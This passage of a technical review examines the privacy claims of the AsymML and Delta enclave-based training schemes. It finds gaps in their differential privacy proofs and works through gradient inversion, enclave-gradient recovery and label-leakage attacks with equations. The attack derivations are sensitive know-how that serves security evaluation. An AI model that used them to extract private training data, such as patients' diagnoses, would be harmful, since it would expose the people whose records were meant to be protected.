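where q is the batch size divided by the number of records, and therefore the chance that a given record is in the batch.

The proof compares how likely the attacker's observation is with the record and without it. If v is the record's residual, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is normally distributed with mean ‖v‖²/2σ² and variance ‖v‖²/σ². The noise has to be large enough that the logarithm rarely exceeds ε. Most batches don't include the record and reveal nothing about it, so the proof allows the logarithm to exceed ε with probability δ/q in batches that include it. For CIFAR-10, δ/q is about 0.016, compared with a stated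 δ of 0.00001.

The theorem allows any positive ε, but its proof covers only values up to 1 because it relies on the standard Gaussian mechanism, which has that restriction. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that many researchers have overlooked the restriction, and proves that the mechanism adds too little noise when ε is large. AsymML's experiments use ε = 1, which is within the limit.

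Niu and colleagues compare AsymML with a scheme that adds noise to the whole input instead of the residual. With ξ at 0.05, AsymML needs a twentieth of the noise for the same guarantee. AsymML was almost as accurate as the original networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the other scheme was much less accurate. The table gives the published noise levels and two figures the paper doesn't report: the largest record norm that would produce these levels under the theorem, and the typical norm of a picture after standardisation.

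| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 | 128 |
| Noise σ on residuals | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Noise σ on whole inputs | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Record norm implied by the noise | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Typical norm of a standardised picture | 55 | 388 |

### The size of a record

Standardisation subtracts the average from each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation, so pixel values have a typical size of 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, so its norm is typically about √3,072, or 55. The theorem needs the norm of the largest record, which is higher. Niu and colleagues say only that they followed standard preprocessing. They don't mention shrinking pictures to a norm near 1 or clipping (scaling down any record whose norm exceeds a fixed limit).

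The accuracy makes it unlikely that they shrank the pictures and left this out of the paper. Noise of 0.12 on each of 3,072 values has a total norm of about 6.7, eight times that of a picture with norm 0.85. The enclave never removes this noise, so a network trained on such pictures would be unlikely to come close to the original accuracy.

If the pictures had their usual size, the accuracy makes sense but the guarantee fails. A residual with 5% of a norm of 55 has a norm of 2.8, and the theorem would require noise of about 8 instead of 0.12. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove a lower limit that applies to all but very large values of δ:

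$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}$$

With a sensitivity of 2.8 and noise of 0.12, this puts ε above 250. No attacker would find that a meaningful limit.

The noise could still make the residuals look like static to someone who doesn't know the picture, because a residual with norm 2.8 has values of about 0.05, less than half the noise's standard deviation of 0.12. But an attacker who has a copy of the picture can compute its residual and compare it with the noisy one across all 3,072 values. The match would stand out by 2.8/0.12, or about 23 standard deviations. Noise that prevents an attacker from reconstructing an unknown picture can therefore do almost nothing to stop them from confirming that a known picture was in the training set.

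### Fresh noise at every pass

AsymML's theorem covers one batch, but CIFAR-10 training runs for up to 200 passes over the data. The first layer receives the same picture on every pass. If the enclave draws fresh noise each time, as the description of the method suggests, the attacker collects up to 200 noisy copies of the same residual. The residual stays the same in all of them while the noise varies, so averaging the copies cancels much of the noise. Zhao and colleagues prove that m releases with independent noise of the same size give as much away as a single release with noise σ/√m. After 200 passes, 0.12 shrinks to

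$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.0085$$

Averaging changes what an attacker can reconstruct. Balle and Wang point out that anyone who knows the distribution of the noise and has a rough idea of the data can remove part of the noise. In the simplest case, the attacker expects each value of the residual to be around zero with a typical size w, and the best estimate has a typical error of

$$\frac{w\,\sigma}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

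With w at 0.05 and noise of 0.12, the attacker's error is 0.046, barely better than the 0.05 from guessing zero everywhere. With the averaged noise, the error falls to 0.0084, a sixth of the typical value, and the residual becomes clearly visible.

These figures assume pictures of the usual size. If the record norm really is 0.85, the values of the residual are so small that even the averaged noise drowns them, but the formal guarantee weakens all the same. Balle and Wang give an exact condition for Gaussian noise that works for any ε:

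$$\Phi(\rho/2 - \varepsilon/\rho) \;\le\; \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\rho/2 - \varepsilon/\rho), \qquad \rho = \Delta/\sigma$$

Here ρ is the sensitivity divided by the noise, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Solving this with AsymML's noise and δ = 0.00001 gives an ε of about 1.3 when the attacker receives one copy of each residual, and about 31 when they receive 200.

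Averaging removes the noise only if the attacker can tell which noisy copies belong to the same picture. If the enclave chose every batch at random and kept its choices secret, the loss of privacy over the whole run would be much smaller. Keeping them secret would be difficult under AsymML's threat model, because the attacker can watch the disk and all memory outside the enclave, and could see which encrypted record the enclave fetches. With residuals of norm 2.8, the attacker could match the copies without seeing the fetches, because two noisy copies of the same residual resemble each other far more than copies of different residuals.

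Data augmentation, which alters pictures slightly on every pass, makes averaging harder. Training on CIFAR-10 usually shifts each picture by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrors it half the time. This gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions, so an attacker would see any exact version only once or twice in 200 passes. But the residual largely moves with the picture, so an attacker who works out the shifts can line up the copies and average most of the pixels. ImageNet training usually crops and rescales pictures more drastically, which makes them harder to align. Augmentation doesn't lower the ε that the theorem can establish, because the bound on each release stays the same.

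In deeper layers, the activations change whenever the weights do, so the attacker can't simply average them. But each of these layers releases another noisy residual of every picture at every pass, and a full account of the privacy loss would have to add up the loss from each one.

### Delta's guarantee

Delta avoids both the unstated record norm and the repeated releases. It bounds the norm of each residual by C, which keeps the sensitivity at or below C for any picture. It also adds the noise only once and reuses the stored bits, so the attacker can't average the noise away. Niu and colleagues remark in the Delta paper that using a picture many times therefore causes no further leakage. Delta can reuse the bits because it freezes the backbone before computing the residuals. AsymML could store noisy residuals only for its first layer, and only without augmentation.

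Delta's theorem sets the variance of the noise from two intermediate parameters, ε′ and δ′, and then converts them into the guarantee:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,C^2 \ln(2/\delta')}{\varepsilon'}, \qquad \varepsilon = \ln\!\left(1 + p\,(e^{\varepsilon'} - 1)\right), \qquad \delta = p\,\delta'$$

Here p is the probability that a batch includes a given record. The standard mechanism, as Zhao and colleagues state it, divides by the square of ε′:

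$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,C^2 \ln(2/\delta')}{\varepsilon'^{\,2}}$$

Delta's theorem and its proof both leave out the square on ε′. When ε′ is below 1, Delta's version adds too little noise. At ε′ = 0.1, for example, the variance is a tenth of what the standard formula requires. When ε′ is above 1, Delta's version adds more noise than the standard formula, which has no proof in that range.

The conversion from ε′ to ε causes a larger problem. It relies on privacy amplification by subsampling. If an attacker sees results from a random sample of the data and doesn't know who is in it, each person is better protected than if everyone had been included. This holds for a single batch, but Delta sends all its stored residuals to the GPU over one pass, and the attacker can keep them. An attacker who does so ends up with a noisy residual of every record in the training set, so no one is protected by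 the chance of having been left out.

Removing the gain from subsampling weakens the published guarantee considerably. For CIFAR-10, Delta uses batches of 64 from 50,000 pictures, so p is 0.00128. Niu and colleagues set δ to 0.000001 and report results at ε = 1.4. Reversing the conversion gives an ε′ of about 7.8 and a δ′ of about 0.0008, which are the values that the theorem itself would support.

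The extra noise from the missing square makes up for part of this. If the noise followed the printed formula, σ was about 1.42C, and Balle and Wang's exact condition gives an ε of about 3.3 at the stated δ. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the dataset could become 96% sure, compared with 80% at ε = 1.4. If the code used the standard formula with the square, ε would be about 11. The Delta paper doesn't report the noise level, so it is unclear which formula applies.

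Both systems define privacy by comparing a real picture with zeros. An attacker may instead want to know which of two pictures a hospital used. The residuals of two pictures can be up to 2C apart, so ε rises from 3.3 to about 7.2 for this question.

### Accuracy under Delta's noise

Niu and colleagues compare Delta with a scheme that adds noise to the whole activation after the first layer. Both use ResNet-18 and a nominal ε of 1.4.

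| Dataset | Noise on the residual (Delta) | Noise on the whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 65.9% | 34.4% |

Without noise, Delta reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on CIFAR-100, so the noise lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 3.4 percentage points. Reducing the residuals to single bits lowered accuracy less, by between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

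The private branch probably accounts for much of Delta's advantage. The main model uses the clean, low-dimensional part of each activation, and by itself comes close to the accuracy of the original network. The other scheme has no clean input. The comparison therefore shows that keeping part of the data in the enclave is valuable, but provides less evidence about how useful the noisy residuals are.

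With very strict privacy settings, the residual model's noisy predictions conflicted with those of the main model and pulled the combined accuracy below what the main model achieved alone. Niu and colleagues suggest that users who need this much privacy train only the backbone and the main model, so that the GPU receives nothing.

### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems concern only the noisy residuals. Under a rule known as post-processing, anything calculated from a differentially private output has the same guarantee as that output, as long as the calculation uses no further private data.

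The gradients that AsymML sends to the GPU fall outside this rule because they depend on the exact merged activations. The updated weights, which include the enclave's share of the gradient, do too. AsymML's theorem covers neither, so it would not limit what they reveal even if the noise hid the residuals perfectly.

The protocol of Ge and colleagues starts with gradients, which an untrusted GPU adds up over a batch and submits. The privacy accounting covers whatever the GPU submits, with random checks for forged results and an allowance for rounding differences. The guarantee limits what someone can learn from the trained model, but it would not protect the records from the GPU's operator, who already has them in that setting.

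Delta claims that its theorem covers all operations in the public environment, arguing that the residual model only post-processes the noisy residuals. However, the residual model also trains on the gradient o_res − y, where y is the true label. The argument works if the labels are public, but in a medical dataset the label may be the diagnosis, which is private.

Delta's theorem has another gap because Delta trains the backbone on all the private pictures before computing any residuals. Removing one picture would slightly change the backbone and therefore the residuals of every other picture. The theorem covers only the change in the removed picture's own residual. One picture among 50,000 probably affects the backbone very little, but a differential privacy guarantee needs a proven limit on this effect, and the theorem provides none. Training the backbone on public pictures would solve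 this problem, because each private picture's residual would then depend on that picture alone.

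## What gradients and weight updates reveal about the inputs

AsymML's privacy theorem does not cover the gradients or the weights, though both depend on the private pictures. Researchers have known since 2019 that gradients alone can be enough to reconstruct the data that produced them.

### Matching gradients

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, studied collaborative training, in which hospitals or other organisations train one model together by sharing gradients instead of records. Their attacker knows the weights W and the gradient ∇W that a participant computed from a private picture and its label. The attacker starts with a dummy picture x′ of random noise and a dummy label y′, works out what gradient they would produce, and looks for the pair that brings it closest to the real one:

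$$x'^{*},\, y'^{*} = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell(F(x', W),\, y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\rVert^2$$

F is the network and ℓ is the loss. The search resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Because the expression already contains a derivative, each step of the search needs second derivatives. ReLU is made of two straight lines, so it has no useful second derivative, and Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the smooth sigmoid in the ResNet-56 they attacked.

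"Deep Leakage from Gradients" recovered training inputs by adjusting dummy inputs until their gradients matched the real ones. It recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-100 pictures and faces almost perfectly, and whole sentences from the gradients of the language model BERT. All these networks had random initial weights. Batches were harder because the N pictures in a batch produce the same gradient in any of N! orders, and nothing steers the search toward one of them. Updating one dummy picture at a time helped, but the attack still worked only for batches of up to 8 and pictures of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

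Zhu and colleagues also tried adding noise to the gradients. Noise with a variance of 0.001 left the pictures recognisable. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%. AsymML adds noise only to the residuals. Some of that noise carries over into the weight gradients, but the enclave adds none to the output gradients it sends to the GPU.

### AsymML's own test

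Niu and colleagues adapted the attack to AsymML. Their simulated attacker matches two quantities that the GPU holds, the partial weight gradient and the input gradient:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_W^{(U)} L - \nabla_W^{(U)} L' \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_X L - \nabla_X L' \right\rVert^2$$

L′ is the loss for the attacker's guess, and λ weights the second term. They set λ to 0.5 and attacked a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 64 pictures. They used the noisy residuals as the first guess and refined it over at most 200 iterations with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier steps. The resulting pictures looked nothing like the originals, and they were still very noisy even when the attacker started from residuals without added noise.

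This is weak evidence that AsymML protects the pictures. A batch of 64 is eight times the largest Zhu and colleagues could reconstruct, and twice the size AsymML uses to train on CIFAR-10. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the original attack works well only on a single image. They do not show the same attack on an unprotected network with a batch of 64, where it would probably have failed too. A more informative test would use a batch size at which the attack succeeds against ordinary training, then repeat the attack with AsymML.

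The optimiser may also have contributed to the failure. Zhu and Blaschko (2020) explain in *R-GAP* that L-BFGS effectively needs third derivatives in this attack, which makes networks with ReLU or similar functions hard to invert. They add that later attackers switched optimisers for this reason. When Zhu and Blaschko replaced the sigmoid in a small network with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU, the original attack's mean squared error rose from 0.00000004 to 0.05. Niu and colleagues do not mention replacing the ReLUs in their ResNet.

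They do report that the attack's loss became very small although the pictures were wrong. Perhaps many different pictures produce nearly the same gradients, which would count in AsymML's favour. But a small loss can be misleading. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked an object detector whose loss differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between a random guess and the correct picture. Rounding made the attack fail in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but it worked in 64-bit arithmetic.

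The experiment's most serious weakness is that its simulated attacker tries to match the partial weight gradient. An attacker who has the noisy residual and ∇_Y L, the gradient with respect to the layer's output, can already compute the partial weight gradient, so matching it adds no new information about the low-rank part. The enclave's share of the weight gradient does contain new information, but the experiment leaves it out.

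### Recovering the enclave's share

AsymML never sends the enclave's share to the GPU separately, but the new weights depend on it. Niu and colleagues trained with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, and with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. In the usual form of this method, with m for the momentum and ω for the decay, one step is

$$v_{t+1} = m\,v_t + g_t + \omega\,\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,v_{t+1}$$

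An attacker who has three successive copies of the weights can solve this for the gradient:

$$g_t = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta_t} - m\,\frac{\theta_{t-1} - \theta_t}{\eta_{t-1}} - \omega\,\theta_t$$

The GPU receives all of these copies. The paper gives the settings as m = 0.9, ω = 0.0005 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve, and anyone who controls the machine can also read them from the training program. The attacker may not need this calculation, because PyTorch updates the weights outside the enclave. The merged gradient therefore presumably passes through ordinary memory, which the threat model allows the attacker to read. Comparing weights would matter more if the enclave updated them.

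Subtracting the GPU's share from the full gradient leaves the enclave's. For input channel j, output channel i and a batch of b pictures,

$$\nabla_{W_{i,j}} L - \sum_{n=1}^{b} \left(X_j^{(U),n} + Z_j^{n}\right) \circledast \nabla_{Y_i^{n}} L \;=\; \sum_{n=1}^{b} X_j^{(T),n} \circledast \nabla_{Y_i^{n}} L$$

The attacker knows everything on the left side of the equations and the output gradients on the right. Only the low-rank parts X(T) are unknown, and the equations are linear in them. The noise Z does not hinder the attacker, because the GPU used the same noisy residual that the attacker subtracts.

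The two-channel example used earlier to explain AsymML's backward pass shows how this works. The second weight was 2, its full gradient 0.02 and the GPU's share −0.08. If this is the first training step, there is no momentum yet, and the weight moves to 2 − 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.001) = 1.9979. The attacker divides the change by the learning rate and gets 0.021. Subtracting 0.001 for the decay leaves 0.02, and subtracting the GPU's −0.08 leaves 0.1. The output gradient was (0.1, 0, 0, −0.2), so the attacker learns that

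$$0.1\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_4 = 0.1$$

where x₁ and x₄ are the outer values of the hidden channel. The true values, 5 and 2, satisfy this equation, but so do many other pairs, and the two middle values do not appear in it at all. Recovering the whole channel would take more equations, which real layers supply because they have many output channels and larger kernels.

### Counting equations and unknowns

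Each weight gives one equation, so a layer with M output channels and k × k kernels gives Mk² equations about each input channel, which has bhw unknown values across the batch. The table compares the numbers of equations and unknowns for the usual version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 3 × 3 kernels and a batch of 32.

| Block of VGG-16 | Output channels | Size of each channel | Equations per input channel | Unknowns per input channel |
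|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 32 × 32 | 576 | 32,768 |
| Second | 128 | 16 × 16 | 1,152 | 8,192 |
| Third | 256 | 8 × 8 | 2,304 | 2,048 |
| Fourth | 512 | 4 × 4 | 4,608 | 512 |
| Last | 512 | 2 × 2 | 4,608 | 128 |

Zhu and colleagues argued in 2019 that an attacker cannot read inputs off the gradients of a convolutional layer, unlike those of a fully connected layer, because a convolutional layer has far more features than weights. In this network, features outnumber weights this way only in the first two blocks. The last block has 36 equations for every unknown.

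The input to the last block is a summary of the picture's features on a 2 × 2 grid, no longer a picture itself. An attacker who recovers it can still add the noisy residual, run the remaining layers and obtain the logits, which AsymML is designed to withhold.

In the early layers, AsymML's decomposition reduces the number of unknowns. The third convolutional layer receives 64 channels of 16 × 16, and the enclave keeps four patterns under the published rule. If AsymML decomposes each picture separately, the low-rank parts of 32 pictures consist of 32 × 4 × 256 pattern values and 32 × 4 × 64 coefficients, a total of 40,960 unknowns. The layer's weights give 64 × 1,152 = 73,728 equations. But these equations multiply unknown patterns by unknown coefficients, so they are no longer linear and are harder to solve.

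In a single step, the first layer gives the attacker only about one equation for every 57 unknowns. However, training reuses the same pictures on every pass over the data. Without data augmentation, and if the enclave always splits a picture in the same way, 57 passes would give as many equations as unknowns. AsymML trains on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes. The attacker would still have to recognise each picture from one pass to the next and solve for about 51 million unknowns per colour channel.

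### Why enough equations may not be sufficient

Having fewer equations than unknowns rules out a full reconstruction from these equations alone, but having enough equations does not guarantee one, because the rank of the coefficient matrix must also equal the number of unknowns. Suppose a single linear layer turns the last convolution's output into ten class scores. The ten errors in each picture's scores sum to zero, so at any one position the gradients of all 32 pictures lie in a nine-dimensional space. Without ReLU or max pooling in between, the attacker could not separate the 32 pictures, however many channels there were. ReLU and max pooling usually raise the rank because they set different entries to zero for different pictures.

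Batch normalisation makes the output gradients of each channel sum to zero over the batch. Adding the same constant to a whole input channel therefore barely changes the equations, so the attacker would have trouble recovering the channel's average level.

Padding, the border of zeros that lets a kernel slide over the edges of a channel, can help the attacker. On a 2 × 2 grid, each corner weight of a 3 × 3 kernel multiplies the value at only one of the four input positions, because it falls on the border everywhere else. The last block's 128 unknowns therefore split into four groups of 32, each with its own 512 equations.

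Rounding is another obstacle. A weight of about 0.05, stored as a 32-bit number, has a rounding error of up to 0.000000002. Dividing by a learning rate of 0.1 to recover the gradient increases the error to 0.00000002, which is harmless. By the last of 200 passes, the cosine schedule has reduced the learning rate to about 0.000006, so the error in the gradient grows to 0.0003, which could exceed many of its entries. Solving the equations can amplify such errors further. Zhu and Blaschko measured condition numbers, which limit how much relative errors can grow, of about 18,000 for the first convolutional layer of a small network and 32 for the third.

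No published test of this attack on AsymML seems to exist. The closest work tries to recover the inputs of convolutional layers in federated learning, where a central server collects the participants' gradients. Zhu and Blaschko's method works backwards from the network's output. At each layer, it combines equations from the gradients with equations from the layer's known output. They tested it on single images. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage*, a 2022 study of linear systems and gradient matching, points out that these systems of equations often lack full rank and that errors in one layer carry over to the next.

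*R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) found that the gradient equations matter much more than Zhu and Blaschko had thought, especially in deeper layers with many channels. Its method handles ReLU and is mainly for single pictures. It reconstructed small pictures from CIFAR-100 and MNIST almost exactly, taking about six seconds on average.

Both methods are limited because the attacker must know the gradient with respect to the layer's output. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) states this condition explicitly for the gradient equations. In federated learning, the attacker has to work out this gradient from the layers above, one after another. AsymML sends it to the GPU at every layer and for every image, so an attacker can solve each layer separately without carrying errors from one to the next.

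### What the output gradients reveal directly

Even without comparing weights, an attacker can tell which outputs of a convolution were negative when ReLU directly follows it, because the output gradients are zero there. *SPEAR* (2024), an attack on fully connected networks, uses such zeros and notes that they make up about half of the gradient entries in an untrained network.

The first layer of VGG-16 produces 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 outputs for each CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 pixel values. The attacker can infer the sign of each output from the zeros, which gives about 21 inequalities per pixel value. Because the attacker knows the kernels and the GPU's part of each output, every inequality restricts the hidden low-rank part. The signs alone leave the picture's contrast uncertain, but they could reveal much of its structure.

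A larger batch would not help, because the GPU receives a separate output gradient for each picture. In later layers, max pooling also creates zeros by passing the gradient only to the largest value in each group, so a zero there does not always mean a negative output.

Batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU removes the exact zeros. It subtracts each channel's mean over the batch, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then rescales the result by a learned factor γ and shifts it. Let Ŷ be the output after the division and g the gradient that comes down through the ReLU. The standard formula for the backward pass is

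$$\nabla_Y L = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(g - \overline{g} - \hat{Y}\cdot\overline{g\,\hat{Y}}\right)$$

where the bars stand for averages over all pictures and positions of the channel. The hidden output Ŷ now appears in a gradient that the GPU receives.

An attacker could try to extract Ŷ. If the next layer is also a convolution, the GPU has already computed the gradient just above the ReLU. The averages in the formula for ∇_Y L are usually small compared with individual gradients, so ∇_Y L follows the gradient from above where a unit was active and stays close to a constant where it was not. The attacker can therefore tell which units were active and work out g. The formula also implies that ∇_Y L is uncorrelated with Ŷ, so the attacker can subtract from g its average and the part proportional to ∇_Y L, which leaves a multiple of Ŷ. They can find the scale because Ŷ has a variance of 1.

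In the first layer, this would give the attacker 65,536 linear equations for the 3,072 values of each picture, with only a mean per channel missing. Solving them would recover the low-rank part. The noise on the residual would offer no protection because the attacker knows the noisy residual.

This attack also appears to be untested, and it depends on details of the implementation. To reduce data transfers, Niu and colleagues combine each convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it, but they do not describe how gradients pass through the combined step. Pooling layers and the skip connections in ResNets would also complicate the calculation. The equations are still good reason to test AsymML's output gradients before relying on its protection.

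### When gradient inversion works in practice

Most gradient inversion experiments study federated learning, where the server usually sees one gradient per participant, already summed over a batch. AsymML's GPU receives more than this, so the results do not apply directly, but they show which conditions make reconstruction easier.

Valadi and colleagues studied a server that follows the protocol, has all the labels and searches for images whose gradients match those it receives. They tested several families of image networks, including recent designs at ImageNet scale, and concluded that reconstruction appears improbable in modern, well-tuned systems, even with a single image per batch. Three object detectors also resisted the attack under normal training. One of them became vulnerable when participants trained in inference mode, in which batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of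 those of the current batch. The study does not cover attacks that use a trained image generator to favour realistic images or attacks that solve equations directly.

These assessments affect whether organisations adopt such systems. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained models to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project.

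How much gradients reveal also depends on the stage of training. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks with a batch size of one over the first five rounds of training. Most produced recognisable pictures only in the first few rounds. One continued to produce sharp pictures, but these showed typical members of the class and did not resemble the training picture.

Shrinking gradients probably explain part of this decline. In an untrained network with ten classes, the error for the correct class is about 0.9. Once the network gives a picture's true class a probability of 99.9%, the error is 0.001, and every gradient from that picture shrinks accordingly. In the linear system for AsymML, the coefficients for this picture would also become tiny, and rounding errors would affect it more. Pictures that the network still gets wrong would remain exposed. Niu and colleagues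 attacked an untrained network, which made the attack easier, although their batch size made it harder.

Larger batches still weaken attacks that search for inputs whose gradients match the observed ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tests a method for improving these attacks on vision transformers, a type of image network, when participants train only small added matrices. With four pictures per batch, the method raised one attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels. The gains were smaller with batches of 16 and 32, where averaging over the batch has the larger effect.

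Attacks that solve for the inputs directly can handle larger batches if the network has a suitable layer. For a fully connected layer with outputs Z, the weight gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = \nabla_Z L \cdot X^{\top}$$

where the columns of X are the inputs in the batch. The server sees only the product and has to work out how to split it into its two factors. *SPEAR* does this by looking for factors with the many zeros that ReLU produces. It reconstructs batches of up to about 25 ImageNet pictures exactly, in around a minute each, but the search time grows exponentially with the batch. If the server also had ∇_Z L, as AsymML's GPU has the corresponding gradient for each convolution, it could skip this search and solve for X directly, provided that the pictures' gradients were independent.

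*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) avoids the exponential search. The attacker looks for a unit in the first layer that only one picture in the batch activates. Dividing that unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the picture exactly. The attacker then subtracts the picture's contribution from the other gradients, which may leave another unit with only one picture's contribution, and repeats the process. Without changing the network, the attacker recovered 94 to 100% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

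This requires a fully connected first layer followed by ReLU, whereas VGG networks and ResNets begin with convolutions. The result does not break AsymML, but it shows that a large batch alone is not a reliable defence. AsymML also cannot hide the batch size, which the attacker can read from the shape of the residuals. In federated learning, the server may not know the exact batch size. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) examines this difficulty.

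Language models are also vulnerable. Because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, an attack called DAGER can check which tokens are consistent with a gradient. *TIGER* (2026) notes that these checks can fail when the gradients contain noise or have low numerical precision. Its attack instead uses the same structure to guide a gradual search, which is more robust to noise and larger batches. Niu and colleagues evaluated AsymML only on image networks, so it is unknown how much the noise in its residuals would hinder such attacks on a language model.

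Delta exposes much less to an attacker. Its GPU computes the residual model's entire weight gradient from the stored bits and the gradient o_res − y, so an attacker who compares successive weights learns nothing that the GPU does not already have.

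## Labels: assumed known, or read from the gradient

The gradient that trains Delta's public model also contains the true label of every training record. How much this matters depends on the dataset, because a label may be a patient's diagnosis or just the name of the animal in a picture.

### Three kinds of label knowledge

An attacker may know the set of classes in a task, the true label of each training record, or the label that the model predicts for a record. The set of classes is rarely secret, since an attacker can count the network's outputs and often guess what the classes are from the service's purpose. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, which may differ from the true label.

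AsymML's threat model allows the attacker to know labels but does not specify which kind. In Niu and colleagues' model inversion test, the attacker uses the set of classes to find similar pictures online and the true label of each record to direct its reconstruction. Their gradient inversion test also needs labels, because computing the loss of a guessed picture requires one. The paper does not specify whether that attacker has the true labels or has to guess them, as the attacker in Zhu and colleagues' work does.

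| Attack | Set of classes | True label of each record | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Helps to find similar public pictures | Directs the search to the right class | Some versions need it |
| Gradient inversion | Needed to compute the loss | Needed, or guessed along with the picture | Not needed |
| Membership inference from scores | Not needed | Not needed in some versions | Scores needed |
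| Membership inference from predicted labels | Not needed | Usually needed for comparison | Label needed |

The Delta paper (Niu et al.) argues that predicted labels and final scores stay private because the enclave adds the two models' logits. It therefore rules out several published attacks that need the full model's predictions. The GPU cannot compute those predictions, but an attacker could try the same attacks using the labels that the residual model predicts. The argument also does not cover the true labels.

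### Reading the label from Delta's gradient

The residual model trains on the gradient g = o − y, where o is the softmax of its own scores and y is the true label. The GPU computed the scores itself, so the attacker knows o and can rearrange the equation:

$$y = o - g$$

Suppose there are three classes and the residual model gives a picture the scores (2, 1, 0). The softmax of these scores is o = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), subtracting it from o leaves (0, 1, 0), so the picture belongs to the second class. The attacker can also identify the class without subtracting, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and so only the true class can have a negative entry in the gradient.

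This is derived from the equations in the Delta paper, which does not discuss the leak. The paper also does not specify whether the enclave computes the gradient or sends the labels to the GPU to compute it, but the label leaves the enclave in both cases.

Noise on the residuals cannot prevent this, because the label enters the calculation after the noise. The noise changes the scores, but the attacker still knows them exactly. Even if the noise completely masked the residuals and the model gave each class a probability of one third, the gradient would be (0.333, −0.667, 0.333), and the negative entry would still mark the second class. The attacker can therefore tell apart with certainty the gradients from two datasets that differ in one label, which differential privacy does not allow at any finite ε unless δ is 1.

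### Single records and batches

Researchers have used this sign pattern since 2020. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, studied an attacker who sees only the gradients of the weights. For the weights that lead to class i in the last layer, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{W_i} L = g_i\,a$$

where a is the activation that enters the layer. All classes share the same a, so the gradient for the true class points in the opposite direction from the others. After a ReLU, a has no negative entries, and the true class is simply the one with the negative gradient.

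Across 1,000 runs with untrained networks, this rule found the correct label every time. The original gradient-matching attack found it in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on a set of faces.

The rule needs the gradient of a single record. A batch average can at best reveal how many records of each class the batch contains, because the average stays the same when two records swap places. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) infers labels for two-class text classification from the sign of the averaged gradient and the average size of the activations.

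Delta's GPU needs a separate gradient for each record's scores, so larger batches do not hide the labels. If the private side averages the loss over 64 records, every gradient entry becomes 64 times smaller but keeps its sign.

AsymML may reveal labels in a similar way, which would make its assumption that the attacker knows them realistic. In the usual VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, a single linear layer turns the 512 pooled features of the last convolution into ten scores. Without batch normalisation, each nonzero entry of the output gradient that the GPU receives for a picture is a weighted sum of the ten entries of o − y. The attacker has the weights, which come from the linear layer, and so has up to 512 equations for ten unknowns.

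Solving them would reveal the label. Adding the label back would then give o, the full network's probabilities, which AsymML is designed to hide. This derivation appears untested, and batch normalisation would complicate it.

### Label leakage in split learning

In split learning, two parties each hold part of a network and exchange activations and gradients instead of data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, give an example from advertising. A media platform knows what its users have viewed, and an advertiser knows which of them bought a product. The platform runs the lower layers and sends their output to the advertiser, who computes the loss and returns the gradient with respect to that output f:

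$$g = (p - y)\,\nabla_f h$$

Here p is the predicted probability of a purchase, y is 1 for buyers and 0 for everyone else, and h is the score computed by the advertiser's layers. The platform knows neither p nor h, so it cannot recover the label by subtraction as Delta's attacker can.

Two simple statistics reveal the labels anyway, and one is the length of the gradient. Purchases are hard to predict, so the predicted probability p tends to be further from the label y for buyers, which makes their gradients longer. When Li, Sun and colleagues ranked users in the Criteo advertising dataset by gradient length, a randomly chosen buyer ranked above a randomly chosen non-buyer more than 90% of the time.

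The direction of the gradient reveals even more, because p − y is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else. An attacker who had one buyer's gradient for comparison separated the two groups perfectly. Without that gradient, knowing which group is smaller can be enough.

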